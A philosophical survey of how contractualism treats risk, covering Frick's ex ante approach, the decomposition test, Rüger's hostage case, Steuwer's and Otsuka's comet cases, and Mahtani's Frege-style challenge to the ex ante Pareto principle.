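A defender of Frick can limit the principle of full information without rejecting it. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve themselves warn that it needs care when ignorance affects the value of an option. Suppose you can go for a run or watch the Oxford-Cambridge boat race, and you would enjoy the race only if you did not know who would win. You should compare the run with watching in suspense, not with watching a race whose result you know. Similarly, Frick's defender can say that giving a vaccine without knowing whom it will fail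 is a different act from giving it with that knowledge. We can justify the first act to each child but not the second, so imagining that we know who the victims will be does not tell us how to judge the act we are considering.

Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve would presumably answer that suspense makes the race more enjoyable, while our ignorance does a dying child no good. If we choose by looking only at how people fare, as their argument assumes, this is a strong answer. But contractualists ask whether people can justify their conduct to each other, and such a justification normally depends in part on what someone knew. A doctor who gives penicillin to a patient with an undetectable allergy can tell the family that she had no way of knowing, which a doctor who had read about the allergy in the patient's file could not say. It is less clear that this justification holds when the doctor knows that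 somebody in the waiting room has the allergy, but not who. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve's objection concerns this kind of knowledge, and Frick has to maintain that it gives no patient a stronger complaint than the odds of harm do.

Scanlon moved part of the way towards Frick. In a debate about when people are responsible for the results of their choices, Alex Voorhoeve had raised an example against Scanlon's account of the value of having a choice. In *Reply to Zofia Stemplowska*, Scanlon (2013) argued that the problem was instead how contractualism handles risk, and that contractualists should sometimes consider the risk of harm ex ante. This departed from his earlier work, and Rüger notes that Scanlon credited a draft of Frick's article. But because Scanlon would consider risk ex ante only in some cases, people's actual losses could still decide others, so his new position does not commit him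 to accepting every gamble that is good for everyone in advance.

### Identified and statistical lives

Discounting complaints by probability also favours people already in danger over larger numbers who each face a small risk. Frick discusses this in an essay on the fight against HIV and AIDS, where money spent on treatment cannot be spent on prevention. Suppose, to invent some figures, that a health ministry can either treat 1,000 patients who will otherwise die or run a prevention campaign that lowers the risk of death for each of two million people by 0.1 percentage points. The campaign would save an expected 2,000 lives, twice as many as treatment. But each patient's claim to escape certain death is a thousand times as strong as the claim of anyone the campaign would protect. If we compare claims one to one, the ministry should treat the patients.

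Critics often accuse people who favour the patients in such cases of sentimentality, of being moved by a face on the news but not by a statistic. Frick offers a principled reason that does not depend on sympathy. The danger falls on particular patients, each of whom has a great deal to lose if we refuse, while the campaign's benefit is spread so thinly that no individual has a comparable claim to it.

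The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose had noticed a similar tension in preventive medicine. In an invented example, treating 10,000 people at high risk lowers each one's chance of a fatal heart attack from 20% to 15% and saves 500 lives, while changing the whole population's diet lowers a million people's chances from 1% to 0.9% and saves 1,000. John (2014), in *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*, argues that ex ante contractualism captures our intuitions in many cases of this kind, whichever account of probability we adopt. In the example, it favours treating the high-risk patients, because each of them gains a reduction of five percentage points, which is worth more to a person than a tenth of a point. But John doubts that the theory can fit all our moral intuitions, and thinks it may be only part of an ethics of risk.

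It fits them badly when the numbers are large. A commenter on *If Contractualism, Then AMF*, an online post about the Against Malaria Foundation, points out that an identified person can outweigh many others even when we are certain to save those others. Suppose we can save either one named woman from certain death or exactly 1,000 people among ten million, without knowing which. Each of the ten million has a one-in-ten-thousand chance of being among those saved, so each has a far weaker claim than she does. If nothing else matters, we must save her and let 1,000 people die. The commenter calls this absurd, and that seems right.

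Frick can avoid the conclusion because he thinks justifiability to each person is only one moral consideration among others, and that the number of lives at stake can outweigh it. The named woman then has the strongest individual claim, but we may still save the 1,000. Anyone who holds this view still has to say how many lives are enough, and contractualists who let numbers matter lose some of their original reason for refusing to add up benefits.

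If drawn losers is the best bet for each of the 1,000 people, then on Frick's argument nobody has a contractualist complaint against adopting it. But given the concession, a critic can still object to the inequality on separate moral grounds, because the scheme is certain to leave 100 people at 2 and 900 at 10.

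## 2015 to 2020: Schemes that later require taking from a particular person

Staged taking gives each of the 1,000 people the same odds on the day of adoption as drawn losers does, so Frick's argument seems to permit it too. Scanlon had foreseen this difficulty. He originally refused to judge principles by people's prospects because some rules are in everyone's interest when a society adopts them but later impose great burdens on a few. Suikkanen (2019), in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, calls this the problem of ex ante rules. Scanlon's example is a rule under which doctors pick a tiny minority at random and force them to undergo painful and dangerous medical experiments.

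The problem is most acute if the experiments are lethal. Suppose, using invented figures, that a disease will kill 1,000 of a country's million people, and that doctors could find a cure by experimenting on ten people chosen by lot, all of whom would die. A rule allowing this lowers each person's risk of death from 0.1% to 0.001%. If we measure complaints by people's prospects, each person's complaint against not having the rule is a hundred times as strong as anyone's complaint against having it. Yet almost nobody thinks this would entitle a doctor to experiment on one of the ten by force.

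### A justification at each stage

Frick's *Contractualism and Social Risk* answers with what he calls the decomposition test. A scheme that requires someone to choose to act at each of several stages passes only if the action at every stage can be justified to each person at the time, given what people know by then. Good odds at the outset are therefore not enough. When the doctor is about to begin the experiment, she knows who is on the table, and she can't tell him that it is his best bet, because he faces certain death while each person outside the laboratory faces a risk of 0.1%. James Lenman and Rahul Kumar gave similar answers.

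Staged taking fails in the same way. It passes on the day of adoption, but after the draw the officials would be taking from 100 named people. Suppose everyone stays at 8 if the officials hold back. Each of the 100 then has a complaint of 6 against going ahead, and each of the other 900 has a complaint of only 2 against stopping, so the officials must stop.

Drawn losers passes because the only act is adopting the scheme, and at that point the odds favour everyone. Mass vaccination also passes, even though it involves a million separate injections, because the nurse who treats the last child is still doing what is best for that child on the evidence she has.

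But the test depends on a prior view about what is justifiable at the later stage. *Savulescu's Epidemic* (2013), an online post, discusses a case from the philosopher Julian Savulescu. An epidemic leaves people unconscious, and only one in six will recover. After a day, doctors can find out which patients are producing the necessary antibodies. Extracting one such patient's blood would save five others but kill him. A policy of extraction would raise each person's chance of survival from 1/6 to 5/6. The post's author usually hears such cases presented as counterexamples to consequentialism, the view that only consequences make acts right or wrong, but finds the consequentialist answer intuitively right in this one.

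By the time the doctors act, they know whom they would kill and whom they would save, and each of those five will certainly die without the blood. If we compare complaints one to one, each is about a death, so they tie. Suikkanen recalls that Scanlon broke such ties in favour of the option to which fewer people have the most serious objection, which would favour extraction. The survival lottery raises the same difficulty, since Y and Z are as easy to identify as the donor. Anyone who wants the test to rule out these schemes has to add that people have a stronger complaint against being killed than against not being saved. Many of us believe that, but then that belief, more than the test, rules out the schemes.

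A second difficulty is that automation could get around a test that applies only to voluntary actions. A machine could draw the ten names, seize those people and perform the lethal experiments without further instructions. The last voluntary action would be switching it on, when everyone's odds are still excellent. Similarly, software could empty 100 people's accounts as soon as the lottery selected them, which would turn staged taking into something very like drawn losers. It is hard to believe that automation makes the experiments permissible. Frick's defender can reply that someone who sets a machine to seize people is responsible for seizing them. This seems right, but then the objection is to using people in a certain way, and would hold even if nobody had to make a second decision.

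Kerah Gordon-Solmon took up the question in *Should Contractualists Decompose?* (2019). According to Queen's University, she offers contractualists a new way of handling substantial risks and benefits, developed from the core ideas of their theory.

### What a draw or a promise could add

The fairness of a lottery matters only once there is a case for taking from somebody. If the officials in staged taking tell a woman that the lottery was fair, that explains why they came to her house rather than her neighbour's, but not why they should take from anyone. A country at war may already have a sufficient case for sending some people to fight, and a fair draw then gives the conscripts a reason to accept that it should be them. But nobody in the worked scheme has to end up at 2, because the officials can leave all 1,000 people at 8.

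A real agreement could add to the justification. If the woman had understood the odds and promised to give up her holdings if her name came up, the officials could appeal to her promise even though keeping it is no longer in her interest. People make similar commitments when they borrow against a house. But such a promise seems to bind people more firmly when it concerns their property than when it concerns their lives. Few of us would let doctors restrain someone who volunteered for the lethal lottery but changed his mind on the operating table.

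Hypothetical consent is much weaker here than a real promise. As with Dworkin's painting, the woman's interests have changed since the time when she would have agreed, and she never promised to give up her objection if they did.

### Adding the risk to the loss

Suikkanen tries to avoid ex ante rules without asking whether each stage is justifiable at the time. He measures complaints by how people actually fare, but also counts having had to live under a serious risk as a ground for complaint. In an example he borrows from Lenman, Jones plays Russian roulette on Smith. If the gun does not fire, Smith can still complain of the danger. If it does, there are two grounds for complaint, the death and the danger that preceded it. Suikkanen allows one person's complaints to combine, but still refuses to add up different people's complaints.

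This gives Suikkanen a way to permit Frick's risky vaccine without discounting anybody's death. A child who dies has a complaint about her death and about having faced a 0.1% risk of it. If doctors had used the safer vaccine, each child would have had a complaint about a paralysed leg and about having faced the certainty of one. He argues that if living under a serious risk is a strong enough ground for complaint, the child with the paralysed leg has the stronger combined complaint.

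If a person's complaint about a risk equals k times the expected loss, then in the worked scheme someone who loses under drawn losers has a total complaint of 6 + 0.6k. Someone who would have won has a complaint of 2 + 1.8k against doing without the scheme, so the scheme is permissible if k is more than about 3.3. On Rüger's values for the vaccines, the risky vaccine is permissible if k is more than about 3.0, so a contractualist who gives risk enough weight to permit the vaccine will probably have to accept drawn losers too. If a paralysed leg lowered well-being only from 10 to 9.9, k would have to be about 109 to permit the vaccine, which is far more than drawn losers requires.

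Suikkanen rejects the forced experiments because their subjects can complain about their pain and injuries, the violation of their autonomy, and the risk that the system imposes on everyone. His argument works only if these complaints together are stronger than those of people who go without a cure. In the lethal version, each side can complain of a death, and the risk is greater without the experiments, so the case against them rests on autonomy. The case against staged taking rests on autonomy too. If k is 5, a loser's complaint is 9 and a would-be winner's is 11, so the scheme passes unless the seizure of property by officials itself adds more than 2 units to the loser's complaint.

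The difference between drawn losers and staged taking may well lie there. But Suikkanen does not say how much autonomy or risk should count. He points out that some version of his view will match whichever verdicts about risk turn out to be correct. This protects the view from counterexamples, but someone who doesn't yet know whether to permit a scheme can't use it to find out.

Suikkanen thinks his approach handles conflicts between rescue and prevention better than Frick's. In Frick's example, a mine can spend its money either on saving Gareth, who is trapped, or on cutting the other miners' risk of death from 3% to 1%. The safety measures would save an expected two lives if there are 100 other miners and 20,000 if there are a million. Suikkanen would save Gareth in the first case but not in the second. He says that in the first case Gareth's complaint that others broke an implicit assurance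 to help him outweighs the complaints of the two miners. With a million miners, he thinks a policy of always rescuing the trapped man would expose everyone to so much danger that their complaints would outweigh Gareth's. But the safety measures reduce each miner's risk by two percentage points in both cases, so it is doubtful that risk to individuals can explain why the number of miners matters.

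### When nobody can see who will die

Hare (2016), in *Should We Wish Well to All?*, argues that prohibitions on killing one person to save five go too far if they forbid what is best for everybody in expectation. Suppose six people are inside identical suitcases. Five of the suitcases lie on a track in front of a runaway trolley, and the sixth is on a footbridge above it. Pushing the sixth suitcase off the bridge would stop the trolley but kill the person inside. Nobody knows who is in which suitcase, so each person has a 5/6 chance of dying if we do nothing and a 1/6 chance if we push.

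The chances are the same as for Thomson's six track workers, but she and many others would normally condemn this method of rescue because it uses someone's body to stop the trolley. Hare's argument starts from dealings with one individual, where it is fine to act in that person's expected interests. Suppose Tom is in one of the six suitcases and the others contain sand. Pushing the suitcase off the bridge lowers his chance of dying from 5/6 to 1/6, and seems no more objectionable than a risky operation that he needs. Hare then argues that an interaction with a group may be made up of many interactions with individuals. When all six suitcases are occupied, one push lowers each person's chance of dying by as much as it would have lowered Tom's.

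A critic can accept everything about Tom and still resist the final step. If Tom is on the bridge when the other suitcases contain sand, his death is a misfortune that helps nobody, but when six people are involved, the death of the person on the bridge saves the other five. Combining the six cases therefore means using one person for the sake of others, which none of the cases involved on its own. Still, it is hard to say on whose behalf we should refuse to push, since each of the six has the same reason to want us to push before anyone opens the suitcases.

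If the suitcases were transparent, most people who object to killing one to save five would also object to pushing one of them. Setiya's *Ignorance, Beneficence, and Rights* (2020) offers an explanation of the difference. He argues that it can be rational to respond more strongly to the particular facts that give us reasons than to the mere knowledge that such facts exist. If I can see Ann on the bridge, I am responding to Ann herself, whereas if the suitcase is closed, I know only that there is somebody whose life gives me a reason not to push. He thinks that reasons in cases of killing and letting die depend on personal acquaintance, and that a theory of rights must include an account of this relation.

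Someone can therefore accept Hare's verdict about the closed suitcases and still hold that people have rights once they are visible. In staged taking, the equivalent change occurs when the officials learn whom the lottery has picked. But it would be troubling if they could avoid the objection by working from account numbers without learning whose they were. A woman who loses her house has just as strong a complaint if the clerk responsible deliberately avoided learning who she was. If acquaintance matters to rights, we need to explain when people may choose not to learn whom their actions affect.

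Having somebody else do the taking would not help the scheme's designers either. *Iterating Badness in the Paradox of Deontology* (2017) discusses an earlier article in which Setiya observes that when we should not harm one person to benefit others, we generally should not want other people to do it either. So if a designer thinks she could not rightly take from the 100 people herself, she should not hope that less scrupulous officials will do it once the names are known.

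Treating closed and open suitcases differently has a drawback. In *People in Suitcases*, Kowalczyk (2023) argues that views which combine constraints on harming with acting in everyone's interest face serious problems when people must make several decisions over time. An online essay from May 2026, *The Best Argument Against Deontology Is About Suitcases*, describes one such case, in which two people are on the track and one is on the bridge. At 12:00 nobody can tell who is where, but by 13:00 everyone will be visible, and there will still be time to push. Pushing at 12:00 would mildly traumatise the two survivors by making them listen to an extra hour of screaming.

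At 12:00, each person's prospects would be best if we waited and pushed at 13:00. Each would have a 1/3 chance of dying instead of 2/3, and no survivor would suffer the additional trauma. But if it is wrong to push someone we can see, we know we will refuse at 13:00. The best remaining option is to push now, which gives everyone worse prospects than pushing later. A contractualist who uses the decomposition test to rule out the later push therefore has to give up a plan that is better for each person in advance. That is awkward for Frick, who defended the risky vaccine on the ground that it was best for each child.

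One might instead make a plan at 12:00 and stick to it. *The Best Argument Against Deontology Is About Suitcases* objects that whether we may push someone we can see in 2020 might then depend on what we foresaw in 1990, before we knew who would be on the bridge. It seems odd that a plan made thirty years earlier could remove a person's protection against being killed, especially if she never heard of it. The awkwardness at 12:00 may be easier to accept, since an hour's screaming is a minor harm and people may reasonably value protection from those who can see them.

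### Wanting to toss the coin again

People may favour a lottery and then want to change its result, even when they are not about to harm anyone. Andreoni, Aydin and colleagues (2020), in *When Fair Isn’t Fair*, recall an example from the economist Mark Machina. A mother has an indivisible treat and two children, Abby and Ben. Like Diamond, she would rather toss a coin than hand the treat to either child. Abby wins. Ben then points out that his mother is again choosing between giving the treat to Abby and tossing a coin, and that by her own account she prefers the coin. She tells him he has had his chance.

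The mother is consistent because she counts the first toss as part of what made her decision fair. If she considered only the chances that remained, she would toss again whenever somebody won. She would also not be giving the children equal chances. For example, if she allowed one more toss when Ben lost the first, but none when Abby did, Ben's chance of winning would be ½ + ½ × ½, or 75%.

Andreoni and colleagues tested whether people behave like this mother. Their 702 participants in San Diego divided lottery tickets between pairs of poor Kenyan families, one of which would receive a $10 donation. A computer had already allocated ten of the twenty tickets, and participants allocated the other ten. If the computer had given one family eight tickets and the other two, a participant could give the first family two and the second eight, so that each had ten. In the main experiments, participants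 later learned whether the winning ticket was one they had allocated, but not which ticket it was. If they had allocated it, they were unexpectedly allowed to reallocate their tickets.

Most participants did not behave like the mother. In one group of 71, participants changed 68.3% of the allocations they were able to revise, usually to an even split of the tickets still in play. Across four groups, participants first equalised the families' overall chances and later split the remaining tickets five and five in 44.3% of decisions. They equalised the overall chances and then left the allocation alone in only 17.2%. The pattern persisted with practice. Most people were not indifferent, either. In a separate group, participants refused in 75% of tasks to shift all their tickets to the family they had favoured less when this would have added 10 cents to the donation, and in 47% when it would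 have added $5.

If people see such changes as lapses, they should want to prevent them. Andreoni and colleagues therefore let 72 participants decide in advance whether to keep the opportunity to revise. Participants chose to give it up 40.6% of the time and to keep it 30.2% of the time, and were otherwise indifferent. But those who had twice switched from equal overall chances to an even split wanted to keep the opportunity more than half the time and to give it up only 17% of the time. Participants who had never revised anything were the most eager to commit, but many of them may have just wanted to avoid entering their choices twice.

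Before learning anything about the winning ticket, another 46 participants had to say what they would want done if it was one of theirs. They asked for an even split in 57% of cases and kept to an allocation that equalised the overall chances in only 16%. Andreoni and colleagues conclude that people most commonly have a stable preference for a simple rule, roughly that one should treat people equally when only luck distinguishes them. Participants often explained their second choice by saying they had used the same reasoning as before.

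They may have been sincere, but if they wanted to give the families equal chances, they made a mistake. Suppose the first family holds all ten of the computer's tickets, so the participant gives all ten of hers to the second. The first family wins if one of the computer's tickets comes up, and under the revised allocation it also has an even chance if one of the participant's does. Its overall chance is 75%, and the second family's is 25%. The first family had already had its chance to win, and the second could fairly complain that the tickets it lost had made the chances equal.

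This need not be an error if fairness applies to each act separately, regardless of how someone's successive acts change the overall odds. Andreoni and colleagues leave open whether participants believed this or had trouble working out the consequences. It would be a strange view for someone who made the first allocation in order to equalise the odds. The experiment also involved small sums and participants with no stake in the outcome, so it provides little evidence of what people would think if they had to ruin somebody.

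Officials who refuse to carry out staged taking are not making the same mistake. In the experiment, one family must win and the other must lose, and helping one after the draw takes something from the other. The families' earlier chances are a good reason to leave the result alone. In staged taking, holding back would leave everyone at 8, while going ahead would inflict a loss of 6 on each of 100 known people. The officials' duties to those people can change after the draw because the officials can now identify them and must decide whether to act against them.

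If the officials expect to refuse, however, they should not tell the public on the day of adoption that the scheme is worth 9.2 to each person. Andreoni and colleagues describe a similar problem with health insurance. It may seem fair to let everyone buy insurance at a fair price before they fall ill and then, once some people are ill, to make insurers accept them on affordable terms. But healthy people who expect this have less reason to buy insurance early. Similarly, staged taking offers favourable odds only if officials will take from the people whose names come up, so a society that would rightly stop them cannot offer those odds.

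## 2015 to 2021: Whether the justification survives better information

In hidden losers, unlike in staged taking, the officials never have to learn whom they will harm before they act. The 100 people out of 1,000 who will be harmed share an undetected trait, and as long as nobody can tell who has it, each person can expect 9.2. If the officials had a list of the carriers, 100 people would each have a complaint of 6, and on Frick's view the officials would have to stop. It seems to follow that losing the list would make the scheme permissible again.

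Rüger describes almost exactly this situation. Doctors have tested the million children and know that a vaccine will fail for 1,000 of them, but their computer system breaks down before they can match the results to the children. On the remaining evidence, every child has a 99.9% chance of surviving. Since Frick counts only chances of this kind, he has to say that the breakdown made an impermissible vaccine permissible, although it did not change which children the vaccine would fail.

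Rüger then adds another vaccine, which fails for a different unknown group of 1,000. The doctors have no reason to prefer either vaccine, so they pick one at random. Before they use it, a technician restores one of two data files, and they learn which children the chosen vaccine will fail. Rüger thinks they should not switch, because that would amount to an unnecessary second lottery. But if complaints depend on what we know, they should switch, since the identified children now face certain death and the other vaccine exposes nobody to more than a small risk. If the technician had restored the other file first, they would have had no reason to switch. Which children died would then depend on which file was restored first, and it is hard to see how the doctors could justify that to the children who lost by it.

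### Twenty-six hostages

Rüger's main example removes the medical details. A villain has locked 26 hostages, from Ann to Zeta, in a row of glass boxes. The last box has ordinary glass and the other 25 have extra-heavy glass. You must choose whether he fires at the last box, killing the person inside, or at the other 25. The heavy glass would stop the bullets, but the debris would permanently disfigure the 25 people and lower each person's well-being from 10 to 9.5. If you refuse to choose, he will kill everyone.

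If you can see Zeta in the last box, a contractualist will tell you to spare her. She stands to lose 10 and nobody else stands to lose more than 0.5. Now make the boxes opaque, so that neither you nor the hostages know who is in the last one. Each hostage has a 1/26 chance of being there. If the villain fires at the last box, each can expect

25/26 × 10 + 1/26 × 0 ≈ 9.62

and if he fires at the other boxes, each can expect

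1/26 × 10 + 25/26 × 9.5 ≈ 9.52

Every hostage now has better prospects if the villain kills whoever is in the last box. Frick's argument from the single child to the million therefore implies that you should let the villain do it. Rüger cannot see why opaque glass should change the verdict, since nothing about Zeta herself made us want to spare her.

He also thinks the example shows that Frick adds up small harms, which contractualists set out to avoid. If there were only ten hostages behind heavy glass, each of the 11 people could expect about 9.09 if the villain fired at the last box and about 9.55 if he fired at the others, which favours sparing the person in the last box after all. The verdict changes once there are more than 20 people behind heavy glass, because 20 losses of 0.5 equal one loss of 10. Yet nobody's disfigurement gets worse when there are more hostages. Rüger quotes C.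 S. Lewis's remark that if two people in a room each have a toothache, nobody in the room is suffering twice as much.

Frick calls this "counting the numbers without aggregating". Each hostage considers only her own prospects, and the number of hostages matters because it affects her chance of being in the last box. That description is fair, but the reasoning gives the person in the last box no more protection than utilitarianism would. Each hostage is in the position of Harsanyi's impartial chooser, so ranking the options by her prospects produces the same order as ranking them by the total, which is 250 if the villain kills one hostage and 247.5 if he disfigures 25. Frick lets other moral considerations outweigh contractualism when very many lives are at stake, but that does not help him here because, as Rüger points out, the total is higher with the killing too.

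Jeff McMahan and Tom Sinclair suggested to Rüger that killing is not in everyone's interest, because one particular hostage is already in the last box. Rüger answers that Frick can't use this argument, because there is also a fact about which children the vaccine will fail, and Frick thinks that fact makes no difference when nobody can discover it.

A defender of Frick might accept the result. If the hostages could call out from their opaque boxes, all 26 would ask you to let the villain fire at the last one. On Rüger's scale, avoiding the disfigurement is worth a 5% risk of death, and each hostage's risk is slightly under 4%. It would be strange to refuse them all for the sake of one person who is asking for the same thing. But she asks only because she does not know that she is the one who would be shot, and Rüger's opponents need to explain why such a request should settle whether she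 dies.

### One leg against forty million small risks

Otsuka argues in *Risking Life and Limb* (2015) that we should discount a complaint by the chance that *someone* will suffer the harm, not by any particular individual's chance of suffering it. On this view, not knowing who the victim will be does not weaken the case for preventing the greater harm.

In *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, Bastian Steuwer (2021) sets out the cases that Otsuka uses and adds one of his own. In each case, a comet is bringing a pathogen that will kill millions unless the government acts. One way of stopping it will release a hazard over Florida that will cause a man named Bob Johnson to lose a leg. The alternative endangers the forty million people of California, and the cases differ in how it endangers them.

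In *Dust*, a cloud will kill exactly one Californian, who has a rare genetic predisposition. In *Wheel*, a roulette wheel will drop a ball on one Californian, and nothing that has happened so far determines which one. In *Guns*, a separate gun points at each Californian and has a one-in-forty-million chance of firing. Steuwer adds *Gas*, in which a gas has a one-in-forty-million chance of turning toxic and killing everyone in the state.

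In all four cases, each Californian's risk of death is one in forty million, and the expected number of deaths is one. The table shows where contractualists would release the hazard if they compared only individual complaints.

| Case | Deaths if California bears the risk | Closest version of the worked scheme | Discounting by what we know (Frick) | Discounting by objective chance (Steuwer) | Discounting by the chance that someone dies (Otsuka) |
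|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dust | One, for certain | Hidden losers | California | Florida | Florida |
| Wheel | One, for certain | Drawn losers | California | California | Florida |
| Guns | None (37%), or one or more (63%) | Drawn losers with independent risks | California | California | Florida |
| Gas | None, or all forty million | Shared fate | California | California | California |

Most people would probably rather take Bob's leg than release the dust, and Otsuka thinks we should do the same in *Wheel*. He grants that there may be no fact about whom the ball would have killed if we never spin the wheel, but he denies that this matters. His view therefore counts against schemes with either drawn or hidden losers, as Reibetanz's rule did.

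Otsuka also says that we still have as good a case for preventing the greatest expected harm when we don't know who the victims will be or how many. *Guns* is such a case. There is a 63% chance that at least one person dies, a 26% chance that at least two do, an 8% chance that at least three do, and so on. These chances add up to one expected death, so it would be odd to worry much less about the guns than about the wheel.

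Steuwer designed *Gas* to challenge this position. The expected number of deaths is again one, but now even the worst-off Californian has only a one-in-forty-million chance of dying, because everyone lives or dies together. To treat *Gas* as seriously as *Wheel*, we would have to add up forty million tiny complaints. But if we may do that, we need a reason not to add up the football viewers' annoyance and leave Jones in pain. One possible reason is that even a tiny risk of death is a different kind of thing from annoyance. Steuwer replies that Frick's supporters could then say the same about *Wheel* and add up the Californians' risks there, which would remove much of the reason for preferring Otsuka's approach.

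Zameska (2025), in *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss*, argues that contractualists who judge by outcomes cannot always treat equal expected losses equally. In one example, you must either fire a revolver with one bullet in its six chambers at someone, or destroy a closed box that has a one-in-six chance of containing a person. Zameska would destroy the box, because we owe justifications to people who exist, and if the box is empty, firing the revolver puts a real person at risk for nobody's sake. But the same reasoning seems to favour destroying the box even if it might contain a hundred people. Zameska admits that this looks extremely implausible and may count against contractualism.

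### The luckless and the doomed

Steuwer proposes discounting a complaint only for objective chance. If an existing fact already settles who will die, we should describe that person by that fact. "The Californian with the genetic predisposition" has a 100% chance of dying from the dust, and her complaint outweighs Bob's. Nobody in California has a complaint like hers about the wheel. The worked scheme therefore fails in hidden losers, where a carrier has a complaint of 6, but passes in drawn losers, as it does on Frick's view.

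To defend this, Steuwer imagines three speeches by a president who has released the hazard over California. The first is to Charlotte Williams of Santa Barbara, who is going to die. The second is to whichever Californian has the genetic predisposition, and the third is to whichever Californian is going to die. Steuwer thinks the first two are equally good, since both address one existing person and a name adds nothing of moral importance. Contractualists ask whether an act is justifiable to someone, even if nobody could find her and tell her so. The third speech, if the president gives it before the wheel spins, addresses no one in particular. If the president spares California and Bob loses his leg, nobody will ever be able to tell him for whose sake he lost it.

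Steuwer also argues that each person under the wheel would have to accept her risk if the choice were hers. If Bob were about to lose his leg, she would have to call an ambulance for him even if it had a one-in-four-million chance of skidding and killing her. So she can hardly complain that somebody else chose not to protect her from a smaller risk at Bob's expense. This argument is persuasive for one person, but less so for all of them together. If the wheel dropped ten balls, each Californian's risk would be one in four million, and Steuwer would still save Bob's leg even though ten people would certainly die. Steuwer accepts that at some number of deaths we should stop following contractualism, just as many philosophers accept that we may violate a right to prevent a catastrophe.

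On Steuwer's view, a loser's ignorance is relevant to hypothetical consent. In hidden losers, the 100 carriers would agree to the scheme only because they do not know about their trait, and they would refuse if someone told them. In drawn losers, a person could know everything about herself and still accept. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve would object that full information includes the result of the draw, but there is no result to know until the draw takes place.

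A medical test brings out the difference. Suppose a test could identify the carriers, who could then stay out of the scheme at 8 while everyone else joined and rose to 10. Each person's prospects before taking the test would be

0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 8 = 9.8

instead of 9.2. Even someone who cares only about prospects therefore has a reason to pay for the test, as long as it costs each person less than 0.6. Officials who refused to buy a cheap test could not claim to have done what was best for everyone in advance. Frick can agree with this, since he permits a vaccine with hidden victims only within justifiable limits on the cost of finding them. His dispute with Steuwer is about what to do when the test is too expensive or does not exist.

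Steuwer supports his claim that doom is worse than bad luck with a story that Anatol Rapoport told, but could not vouch for, about an Allied air base in the Second World War. Only one in four of the airmen could expect to survive their missions. Under another plan, half would fly one-way missions with extra bombs and too little fuel to return, and the other half would stay behind. Each man's risk of death would fall from 75% to 50%, but the base rejected the plan. Steuwer thinks the plan would have been just as objectionable if all the men had taken off without knowing whose planes carried the bombs. He may be right, but the commanders would still have been sending men on missions designed to kill them, which may explain much of our reaction. Steuwer says he would feel the same if a saboteur had drained the tanks and the commanders had merely declined to call the planes back. The plan would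 also have saved a quarter of the airmen, so rejecting it was less obviously right than he supposes.

Rüger doubts that objective chances exist at the physical level, and thinks a moral theory becomes much less attractive if it depends on them. If physical laws already determine everything, the roulette wheel's victim is fixed in advance too. Steuwer replies that chance depends on the level at which we describe the world. The exact force on a coin may determine how it lands, but nobody can choose to flip it with a force between 0.18345 and 0.18348 newtons. People can only choose to flip the coin, and no description of the world in terms of people and coins settles the result in advance. Once the coin has landed under somebody's hand, the result is settled and we just don't know what it is.

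This reply lets Steuwer keep his distinction, but he still has to show that it matters. He accepts that it could affect whether we should use a vaccine, because deaths from a random mutation are bad luck while deaths from an inherited trait are doom. A parent whose child had died might well wonder why the mechanism should matter so much. Whether a death counts as luck or doom also depends on the moment we choose, as Zameska points out about the revolver and the box. The cylinder's spin was random, but by the time you pull the trigger the bullet is already in one chamber. Similarly, if officials in the drawn losers case held the draw on Monday, sealed the names in an envelope and adopted the scheme on Tuesday, they would have turned the case into hidden losers. Steuwer would have to forbid this but allow them to adopt the scheme on Tuesday and hold the draw on Wednesday.

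Spiekermann's test, whether the result could easily have gone the other way, seems to handle the envelope better. It requires that the loser herself could have won, so it can rule out even a lottery whose original draw was random. Two people aged fifty might, for example, settle a claim by looking up the numbers that once decided where they went to university. Both had a fair chance when the university drew the numbers, but with a different number the loser might have studied in another city and become a rather different person. Monday's draw avoids this problem, because a different result would not have changed anyone's life before the scheme. The problem is acute for an inherited trait, since someone without the trait might have been a different person altogether.

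Contractualists disagree about which of these distinctions matters. Rüger returned to the subject in 2025 with a survey, *Contractualism and Risk*, and Zameska's article appeared at the end of that year.

### One patient with two names

Steuwer counts the carrier's complaint under the description "the person with the trait", while Frick counts it under her name. The philosopher Anna Mahtani argues in *Frege's Puzzle and the Ex Ante Pareto Principle* that this choice of description affects almost every use of the ex ante Pareto principle. The logician Gottlob Frege observed that we can believe something of the evening star without believing it of the morning star, although both are Venus. Similarly, we can believe that a person has certain prospects under one description without believing it under another.

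In Mahtani's example, a doctor named Penelope expects two patients, Alice and Belinda. She hears that a Ms Smith has arrived and that a Ms Jones will be late, but does not know which of them is Alice. She has one dose of a medicine, which she can give to Ms Smith or divide between the two patients. A full dose would benefit a patient by 10, half a dose by 4, and no dose by 0.

| | Alice | Belinda | Ms Smith | Ms Jones |
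|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole dose to the first arrival | 5 | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| Half a dose each | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Giving away the whole dose is better in expectation for both of Penelope's patients if she thinks of them as Alice and Belinda, but much worse for one of them if she thinks of the same two people as Ms Smith and Ms Jones. So "better for everyone in expectation" has no definite meaning until we specify how to describe the people involved.

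Mahtani argues that counting only proper names would not help, because anyone can introduce a name for "whoever arrived first". Counting only the descriptions that matter morally would require a moral judgment that the principle was supposed to do without. She therefore considers two general repairs. The first treats an option as better for everyone if it is better under *some* set of descriptions that covers each person exactly once.

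This turns the principle into a version of utilitarianism. Suppose six people's prospects under a policy are 6, 2, 1, 1, 1 and 1, and someone has rolled a die that we can't see. We can describe one person as "the first on the list if the die shows 1, the second if it shows 2" and so on, and describe the other five in the same way, each starting at a different place on the list. Under these descriptions each person can expect 2, which is the average, and any policy with a higher total is better for all six. Harsanyi got the same result by imagining a chooser with an equal chance of being anyone, but these descriptions apply to real people.

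Mahtani prefers the second repair, on which an option must be better for everyone under *every* such set of descriptions. Hidden losers fails because "the oldest person with the trait" can expect 2, and drawn losers fails because "the first person the draw picks" can also expect 2. Only shared fate passes, since everyone gets the same in each outcome, however we describe them. The other versions could still be justified, but defending them requires an argument other than that they are better for everyone in advance.

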